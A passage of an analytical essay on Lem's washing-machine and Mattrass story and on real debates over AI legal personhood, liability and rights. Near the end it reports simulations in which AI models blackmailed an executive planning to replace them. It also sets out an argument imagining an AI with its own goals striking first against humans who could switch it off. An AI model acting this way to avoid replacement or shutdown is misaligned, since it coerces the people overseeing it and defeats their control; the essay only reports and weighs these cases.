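The Department appeals to the Bible on the unfortunate advice of a theologian, Superintendent Speritus. The lawyer uses quotations to show that God programmed Eve from a single body part, a very eccentric method by human standards, and that nobody in his right mind takes her for a robot. This is a valid counterexample to the rule that only the usual method produces human beings, and the Department can hardly reject an authority it chose itself. But Eve is a poor precedent for Mattrass, because she came from Adam's body yet was neither Adam nor his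 daughter. If the robots are like her, they are new persons, and the lawyer has to give up both of his accounts of them.

### Father, son and planet

The Department now charges Mattrass and his successors with breaking the Mac Flacon Acts. As a robot or robots, he has taken possession of a celestial body, and machines may not own planets or any other real estate.

The lawyer takes the entire file to the Supreme Court. He argues that the Department's papers, read together, make Mattrass his own father, his own son and a celestial body. They also treat a citizen's body as a planet, which is a legal, logical and semantic absurdity.

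The Department caused only part of the confusion. It held that Mattrass was dead and then charged him with an offence, and it called the robots both his property and the culprits. But it was the lawyer who introduced the father and the son, which the Department denied for most of the case. This half of the reply succeeds because the Department contradicted itself and because nobody checks which side made which claim.

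The other half is sound. Someone can possess only what is separate from himself, so if the robots are the planet, they have not acquired anything by being it.

Neither side notices a harder problem in the final Act. Mattrass built these robots, so if he survives as them, he owns them, yet as a machine he cannot own himself. The Act doesn't resolve this because Congress assumed that a builder and his machine would always be two individuals, and on the lawyer's first theory they are one.

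### The lawyers' meeting

The newspapers soon write about nothing but the "state-planet-father-son". The bar association calls a special session on the case of the United States against a defendant described variously as Katody Mattrass, Katody the First, the fruit of the union of Mattrass and Fortinbrass, and the planet in the Crab Nebula. Tichy receives an invitation, arrives late and finds the hall full.

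A white-haired speaker explains that only an ignorant layman would see this as a man named Mattrass who has turned himself into robots and grown on a scale of one to a million. Lawyers must first decide whether they face a human being, a robot, a state, a planet, children, a gang, a conspiracy, a demonstration or an uprising. International law applies if the robots are a state, but the ordinary rules on keeping order in the street apply if they are merely an unlawful electronic crowd.

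Professor Pingerling, an expert on international law, recalls that the United States was once an English colony, declared its independence and became a state. He argues that if Mattrass was sane when he turned himself into robots, his founding act is valid and his nationality is electronic, but if he was mad, the law cannot recognise the act. A much older man objects that the founder's descendants may be sane even if he was not. He argues that although the state began as the symptom of a private illness, its electronic citizens have accepted it, as many peoples in history have put up with mad rulers, so it exists in fact and therefore in law.

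The old man is right about sanity, since the Montevideo Convention of 1933, the usual starting point for defining a state, has no clause on the founder's mental health. It lists a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Mattrass would struggle with the first two, because his only territory is his own body and, if the robots are all one man, the population is one. International lawyers still dispute whether existence in fact is enough for existence in law. Nobody at the meeting mentions the *Bozydar*'s computer, whose robot state does have a planet separate from its citizens.

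When Pingerling protests that Mattrass was an American citizen, the old man goes through the legal possibilities. If the United States recognises the new state, it has no claim on Mattrass. If it does not, the answer depends on whether Mattrass is a legal person. If he is not, the nebula contains a heap of scrap, which is a matter for the street sweepers of the space cleaning service. If he is, the law of space allows the police to arrest him on a planet or aboard a ship. He is on a planet, so the government must ask for his extradition, but there is nobody to ask, and the planet is Mattrass himself. The old man concludes that the place is a legal void and that, in law, the problem does not exist.

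The argument breaks down at extradition. A government requests extradition because it may not send its police into another state's territory, but this branch of the old man's argument already assumes that there is no other state. Pingerling began to give the answer but never finished his sentence. States often claim jurisdiction over their citizens wherever they are. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), for instance, the Supreme Court let the government prosecute Americans for a fraud against it that they had plotted at sea. An American in an ownerless nebula could likewise be prosecuted if he had broken a law of that kind. The extradition puzzle also requires Mattrass to be "on" a planet, which he can't be if the planet is his own body.

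Some twenty speakers follow over the next six hours. With faultless logic, they variously prove that Mattrass exists, that he doesn't, that he has broken a whole series of laws and must be scrapped, and that he has broken none. A lawyer called Wurpl suggests that he is sometimes a planet, sometimes a robot and sometimes neither, a compromise that infuriates everybody. The idea has some merit, since the commander did watch him change from a figure into a ball. But a court has to know that the defendant before it is the one it charged, and under Wurpl's proposal Mattrass could escape the charge by changing shape.

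Milger, an academic assistant, then proves that there are about 300,000 Mattrasses, and that they are one person repeated many times. "One person" could mean one kind of person or one individual. A library with three copies of *Solaris* has one novel and three books, and burning a copy destroys a book but not the novel. If the robots are separate individuals of one kind, destroying one of them would be a killing, but if together they make up one individual, it might be no worse than a haircut.

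The robots cannot each be Mattrass in the strict sense, because then the robot in the left foot and the robot in the right ear would be the same individual, and they are hundreds of miles apart. Mattrass avoids this problem when he speaks to the robots as if they were his hands and feet, because the parts of one man can be in different places. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that a person who divided in two would be identical with neither of the resulting people, yet would have in each of them everything that matters in survival. On that view, Mattrass may be right to be content with his condition but wrong to think he is still one man.

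Milger's figure of 300,000 robots also fits badly with the patrol's measurements, which imply a giant who would need a box of about 1.5 million cubic miles. Even if he filled only a quarter of that space, robots of human size would have to float more than a mile apart. Packed together, they would make a ball about forty metres across. Either Milger has missed almost all of the robots, or the body in the nebula is a very sparse formation.

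Judge Wubblehorn rejects the entire discussion. He argues that if Mattrass was human and turned himself into robots, the robots are somebody else. They are not human, so they are nobody, and the nebula, which contains nobody, doesn't present even a physical problem. Wubblehorn uses "nobody" to mean first "no human being", then "no person", and finally "nothing". The Glumbkin amendment gives intelligent machines limited legal personality, so the robots can't be dismissed as "no person", and the patrol's measurements rule out "nothing".

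### The compass and the X-ray machine

By this time angry lawyers are jostling Tichy, and the stewards and medical staff are busy. People start shouting that electronic brains disguised as lawyers are in the hall and must leave at once, because they are biased and have no right to attend. The chairman, Professor Hurtledrops, walks along the rows with a small compass, and whenever the needle swings towards someone, the stewards throw him out. Half the hall empties during the speeches of Fitts, Pitts and Clabenti, and Clabenti has to leave mid-sentence.

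Tichy is nearly thrown out too. The stewards have him by the collar when he empties his pockets of a penknife, a tin-opener and a metal egg for brewing tea, and the needle settles. A compass detects iron, so the test can wrongly identify a man with metal in his pockets as a robot and miss a robot with a plastic body. In the next of the Memoirs, a woman at a newspaper kiosk also takes Tichy for a robot when she notices his metal dental crowns.

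The chairman therefore brings in an X-ray machine. It shows plastic, corundum, nylon, crystal and even straw under the faultless suits, and Tichy hears of somebody in a back row who is made of yarn. English and German lawyers call a person who acts as a front a straw man. Lem may have had that in mind, though he wrote in Polish and the scene doesn't develop the idea. The speeches continue throughout. One lawyer considers Mattrass an accident of the cosmos. Another considers him a cosmic agglomeration, a claim Tichy thinks he has heard before.

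When the last speaker has gone, Tichy and the chairman are alone. The chairman is holding the compass, and nobody has tested him with it. Without knowing why, Tichy takes it out of his hand, and the needle turns to point at the chairman. Tichy taps the chairman's stomach, which rings like an iron barrel, and by reflex throws him out as well.

The speeches do not support the accusation of bias, even though the discovery that the speakers were robots makes it look justified. Robots argued that Mattrass should be scrapped, that street sweepers should deal with him, and that he was nobody. They disagreed as much as human lawyers would. The discovery also makes their arguments no better or worse. The old man was right about sanity and wrong about extradition, whatever he was made of.

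The expulsions do prejudge the debate, though. The meeting was held to decide the legal status of a being composed of robots, and the stewards answer that question by force while the experts are still speaking. Anyone who shouts that robots have no right to attend assumes that they lack the standing under discussion. Both tests also examine only materials, and the physicists from Harvard had already addressed the idea that lifeless materials settle the matter.

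Lem is also making fun of lawyers, whose reasoning is so mechanical that a hall full of machines can pass for lawyers, just as a washing machine passed for a senator. Mattrass, who regards humanity as scaffolding, would have drawn a different conclusion from the meeting. Robots have taken over even the argument about what robots are, and the only human in the audience is Tichy, whose clothes have lost all their buttons. He walks up and down the empty hall for a while, decides there is nothing for him to do there, and leaves the case unsettled.

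## Actual AI law and the story's use by legal scholars

Lem published the story almost twenty years before lawyers began to write regularly about machines as possible legal persons. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) discusses several early writers, including Sam Lehman-Wilzig, who surveyed the powers of thinking machines in 1981, and the lawyer Robert Freitas, who wrote for the magazine *Student Lawyer* in 1985. Freitas observed that robots were "just inanimate property without rights or duties", thought this might need to change, and expected disputes over liability as robots became more common.

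### Lawyers and Lem

Legal writers seem to have made no use of the story. Searches under its English, Polish and German titles found no legal work that quotes it or builds an argument on it. A footnote may exist somewhere, since much older legal writing in Polish and German is not online.

Lem's absence is most surprising in Polish legal scholarship. Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec do not mention him in their 2017 article on the responsibility of autonomous machines. Neither does Jankowska (2015), in *Podmiotowość prawna sztucznej inteligencji?* ("Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligence?"), although she mentions the robots of *Star Wars* and the film *Minority Report*. Pietrzykowski (2016), in *Ludzkie, niezbyt ludzkie* ("Human, Not Too Human"), does not list Lem in his bibliography, though he discusses ideas closely related to the Mattrass case. One is the ship of Theseus, the puzzle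 of whether a ship is still the same one after every plank has been replaced. He also proposes that the law treat every human being as a person on the basis of species alone, but require non-humans to have sufficiently developed minds. Under that rule, Mattrass might lose his legal personhood as a human and regain it as a robot.

Lawyers who turn to Lem choose other books. In 1989, Philipps asked in *Gibt es ein Recht auch für ein Volk von künstlichen Wesen* whether there could be law even for a people of artificial beings, provided that they have understanding. The question adapts Immanuel Kant's remark that even a people of devils could set up a state if only they had understanding. Philipps opens with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and later uses Lem's novel *The Invincible*, about a planet ruled by swarms of tiny machines. *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by the Polish law firm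 Kancelaria Skarbiec, draws on *Golem XIV*, in which a superintelligent computer lectures to humans. Asimov may be more popular with lawyers partly because his laws are short enough to quote in a footnote, unlike the Act with thirteen sponsors in Lem's story.

### Who pays for the damage

The European Parliament also drew on Asimov in its resolution of 16 February 2017, which asked the European Commission to propose civil-law rules on robotics. Księżak and Wojtczak (2020), in *Prawa Asimova, czyli science fiction jako fundament nowego prawa cywilnego*, an article on whether legislators can build on Asimov, note that the resolution's first recital mentions Frankenstein, Pygmalion, the golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots. The resolution's first general principle invokes Asimov's laws and applies them to designers, producers and operators, because the laws cannot be turned into machine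 code.

Księżak and Wojtczak doubt that a civil court could apply these laws. A program that wins at poker makes its opponents poorer, and a robot that cleans a warehouse well may cost a cleaner his job, but neither loss is unlawful. To decide which harms count, the court would have to go back to the ordinary law of damages. They suspect that Parliament still held an old idea of the robot as an artificial human. Lem's washing machines, with their film-star figures, reflect the same idea.

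In its resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to consider a list of options, one of which was to create the status of electronic person. In the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might have this status and be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a register in which each robot would have its own number. These measures matter because a robot can only make good the damage if it has money or an insurer.

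More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed it. In 2019 a Commission expert group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, because the law could attribute the harm they cause to existing persons. The European Parliament also dropped the idea, stating in an October 2020 resolution on AI liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to help victims prove their claims against the companies behind AI systems, but withdrew it in 2025. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which did become law, treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

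Europe has moved in the opposite direction from Lem's Congress. Senator Mac Flacon began by excusing owners who knew nothing of their machines' crimes. Product liability makes the manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect whether or not he was at fault, so ignorance is usually no defence. But the victim still has to show that the product was defective, and a washing machine that robs a bank may not be, because it may be doing what its customers wanted.

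Courts have also decided cases about automated machines by assessing human conduct, without treating the machines as electronic persons. Jankowska describes a 2007 case in Munich about a car that caused damage while using its parking software. The court called it careless for a driver to rely blindly on the program. She also reports that in a 2006 case on the surgical robot Robodoc, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held the doctor responsible if he had not told the patient about the possible complications.

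The case for machine liability, which Leon Wein made in 1992 in "The Responsibility of Intelligent Artifacts", starts from situations in which no such human is at hand. An employer is ordinarily liable for wrongs that his employees commit at work. If a machine takes over an employee's job, there is no human wrongdoer for whom the employer can be liable. Wein wanted the law to be able to judge the machine's conduct as it would have judged the employee's, and to make the business pay. He compared the business with a slave-owner, whom the law had once held liable for damage done by his slaves.

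Under Wein's approach, the owner of a criminal washer could not avoid liability by proving that he didn't know about its crimes. He might avoid it if the washer joined a gang in its spare time, though, because employers are liable only for wrongs connected with the job, such as ruining a customer's shirts.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant gave the best-known warning against robot persons in "Of, for, and by the people" (2017). They accept that a legislature could create such persons, since legal personality is a bundle of rights and duties that the law can grant separately. But they object that people could use a robot to avoid liability for harm they had caused. A robot could also violate someone's rights itself, and the victim would then have a claim against something that has no assets and that a judgment would not deter. They compare this with the International Tin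 Council, an organisation of states that had its own legal personality and ran out of money in 1985. Its creditors sued the member states, and the House of Lords held in 1989 that the states did not owe the Council's debts.

Jankowska had described a similar arrangement two years earlier. A manufacturer might give each robot 10,000 euros, and the law would make the robot liable up to that amount. If the robot then caused an injury worth 200,000 euros, the victim would bear 190,000 and the manufacturer would pay nothing more. She points out that Polish law does not let a producer exclude or limit his liability for a dangerous product, so the arrangement would work only if the legislature dropped that rule. She also asks who would benefit if the robot made money by trading. She concluded in 2015 that existing law made new legal constructions unnecessary for the time being.

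Lem foresaw people hiding behind their machines, as Bryson and her co-authors fear they will, in the owners who secretly plan robberies with their spin-dryers. But these owners rely on the exemption in the first Mac Flacon Act, when the machines are still only things, so robot personhood cannot be the cause. The story also differs from the European debate in that no one sues a washing machine for money. Lem's Congress gives machines legal personality so that courts can punish them, whereas the European Parliament was thinking mainly about compensation.

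### Would punishment mean anything?

No country lets a court convict an AI system of a crime. But in *Wybrane zagadnienia z zakresu usankcjonowania odpowiedzialności karnej autonomicznych robotów* ("Selected Issues in Establishing the Criminal Liability of Autonomous Robots"), Jankowska-Prochot (2025) ranks AI's responsibility for criminal acts among the most important questions for criminal-law scholars this century.

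Brożek and Jakubiec argue that a legislature could make machines legally responsible, since law is a human convention and can declare anything responsible, but that the law would exist only on paper. People hold one another responsible through what philosophers call folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining conduct by beliefs, wishes and intentions. As long as people do not see machines as agents of this kind, Brożek and Jakubiec expect the statute to remain "law in books" and never become "law in action", though they allow that our concepts may change.

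Jaap Hage, a Dutch legal theorist, took the opposite view in the same journal in the same year. He argued that physical processes in the brain produce what people do, just as physical processes in a computer produce what a program does, and that nobody has found responsibility as a further component of human beings. In his view, people attribute responsibility to one another as a practice, which they could extend to machines. Whether they should depends on whether it would have good effects.

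Hage's test runs into the difficulty that Brożek and Jakubiec raise, so the two positions are closer than they look. Holding a machine responsible can have good effects only if it changes somebody's behaviour. It might change the machine's, if the machine can take a penalty into account. It might also change the manufacturer's, but fining the manufacturer would do that more directly.

Brożek and Jakubiec's obstacle is absent from Lem's story, where everybody sees the washers as agents. The police arrest them, women accept their marriage proposals, and a court hears evidence about their sanity. The criminal law still fails, because the machines and their owners find ways around it. So even if the obstacle disappeared in reality, a legislature would still have to make the penalties hard to avoid. The obstacle may already be smaller than it was in 2017, now that so many people talk to chatbots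 every day and describe what the programs "want" or "think", though that is still some way from blaming a chatbot as they would blame a thief.

Whether a penalty can influence a machine is partly a technical question. One condition for personhood that Jankowska takes from Samir Chopra and Laurence White is that legal liability must hurt enough to make the machine perform its duties. Lem's washers meet this condition because they do not want to be scrapped. Księżak and Wojtczak likewise mention removing an AI from circulation as a possible sanction. Removing an ordinary program would protect the public, as taking an unsafe car off the road does, without deterring anything.

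### Companies without people

In the story, a machine that may not own property pays a human to own it. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has described a way to do without the human. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of company whose members can arrange its affairs largely as they please through an operating agreement. It has four steps:

1. A human founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
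2. The human adopts an operating agreement under which the company will act as a certain piece of software determines.
3. The human transfers to the company whatever property the software is to control.
4. The human resigns, and the company continues without any members.

The software still has no legal personality, but the company is a legal person that can own a building, sign a lease and sue a tenant. If the arrangement is valid, it also avoids the problem with Lem's fronts, who can steal from a machine because it dares not sue. Bayern's company could sue openly, since it would be the true owner.

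The last step is the weak point. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after ninety days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, or that two companies could each be the other's member. Matthew Scherer, another American legal writer, replied in 2018 that courts would not accept this reading of the statutes. Lynn LoPucki took the possibility seriously in the same year and thought it dangerous, because states compete for fees from new companies and have little reason to ask who controls them. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a duty to report the people who own or control them, so a company run by software would now be harder to notice.

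Some state legislatures have barred legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah followed in 2024, forbidding government bodies to recognise legal personhood in a longer list of things, including artificial intelligence, land, weather, plants and astronomical objects. Lem's Mattrass, who was a robot and a planet, would fall under both artificial intelligence and astronomical objects. There is no sign that any of the legislators had read Lem, and they were mainly reacting to campaigns for the rights of rivers and animals.

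Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would declare AI systems non-sentient, deny them personhood, and bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as directors or managers of a company. Humans and companies would be responsible for any harm the systems cause. The bill will lapse if it does not become law by 31 December 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends.

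The laws in Idaho and Utah do not affect Bayern's arrangement, because they deny personhood to software and the arrangement does not require the software to be a person. Ohio's ban on AI managers comes closer to preventing it. But a human manager could still sign whatever the software recommends, and a court would have to find out whether he ever disagreed with it. Lem's Congress has the same problem with fronts.

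Lem's Congress took away the machines' copyright but overlooked patents, while US courts have denied machines both. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register the copyright in a picture with his program as its author, and a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Another federal court held in 2022 that an inventor must be human. Publishing under a writer's name, as the washers do, still works if nobody asks how the writer produced the book.

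### Rights for machines, for and against

Supporters of some form of AI personhood now tend to avoid the question of whether machines are conscious. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) describes an instrumental case for personhood as a convenient fiction that simplifies responsibility and commerce, and reports that some advocates hope it will close gaps in accountability. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and colleagues defended a version of this case in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems, and they want to separate its parts. An AI agent that makes contracts might, for example, need an identity that others can sanction, but not a vote.

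Lem's limited legal personality is a badly chosen bundle of this kind, because it contains the duty to stand trial but no protection against dismantling before the trial. Not every judge would accept that rights and duties can be granted separately. In a 2015 case about two chimpanzees, Justice Barbara Jaffe of New York wrote that the law sorts entities in an "all-or-nothing" fashion when it decides who can have rights. Companies are a fair counterexample, since they can own property and sue but cannot marry. The harder problem for Leibo and his colleagues is that, as Bryson and her co-authors pointed out, a sanction against an agent with no assets does nothing for the people the agent has harmed.

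Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for more substantial rights in "AI Rights for Human Safety", first circulated in 2024. They imagine an AI with its own goals and humans who may switch it off whenever they like. Each side has reason to strike first, whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off at peace. If the AI could own property, make binding contracts and sue for damage, both sides could gain more from trade than from conflict. The argument works only if courts can enforce the contracts against the AI as well as for it, and if the AI is not powerful enough to take what it wants.

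Events in the story happen to fit this argument. The rich machines run companies and pay wages, while riots break out among machines that cannot buy spare parts. However, a comic story is not evidence for a theory of conflict, and Lem's rich machines made some of their money through crime.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, argued against AI rights in August 2025 in an essay titled "We must build AI for people; not to be a person". He expects developers to be able to build systems that seem conscious within a few years, and sees no evidence that existing systems are conscious. He fears that many people will believe the systems that seem conscious really are, and will campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He therefore asks companies not to build systems that imitate a person with feelings and wishes. Snodgrass and Newton had strong commercial reasons to build such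 systems, as do firms that sell artificial companions today. Suleyman's argument does not refute Leibo's, because a machine can be given a legal identity for making contracts without anyone believing it has feelings. His argument is stronger against anyone who would grant rights because a machine asks for them.

### Machines with human motives

Lem did not believe in the kind of machine he put into the story. Mazur-Lejman (2017) reports his view, taken from a later non-fiction book, in *Etyka robotów w bajkach* ("The Ethics of Robots in Fables"), a literary essay that also mentions the European Parliament's work on robots. Lem held that machines are built differently from humans and function differently, so they would probably never think as humans do. He called them processors and said they lacked a personality.

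The washers, by contrast, want money, sex, fame and a long life, and much of the plot depends on these desires. Copyright matters to a washing machine only if it cares about being an author or about the royalties, and a sentence of 25 years' floor polishing is a punishment only if it would rather do something else. The definition of autonomy in current legal writing requires much less. Forster and Rieder (2021), in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte* ("Robots as Legal Subjects"), describe autonomous agents as machines that learn, change their own rules of behaviour as a result, and carry out decisions without outside control, all of which a system can do without caring what happens to it.

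The difference is smaller than it was when they wrote. In simulations that Anthropic published in June 2025, AI models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Lem's washers would have done the same, but the blackmail does not show that the models feared for their lives. They may have been protecting an assigned goal or reproducing a pattern from the human writing in their training data. The explanation matters to a court that wants to deter them, because a threat of deletion works only on a system that would change its conduct to avoid being deleted.

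Real AI systems also lack the washers' bodies. Humperlson had to take his machine apart to keep it from being tried, and everybody could still see which parts had been the defendant. A company may run thousands of copies of the same model at once and replace them all with a new version before a case comes to court. If one copy commits fraud, the judge has to decide whether the accused is that copy, the model or the whole service. Lem raises this question only with Mattrass, when the lawyers cannot agree whether the robots in the nebula are one defendant or 300,000.
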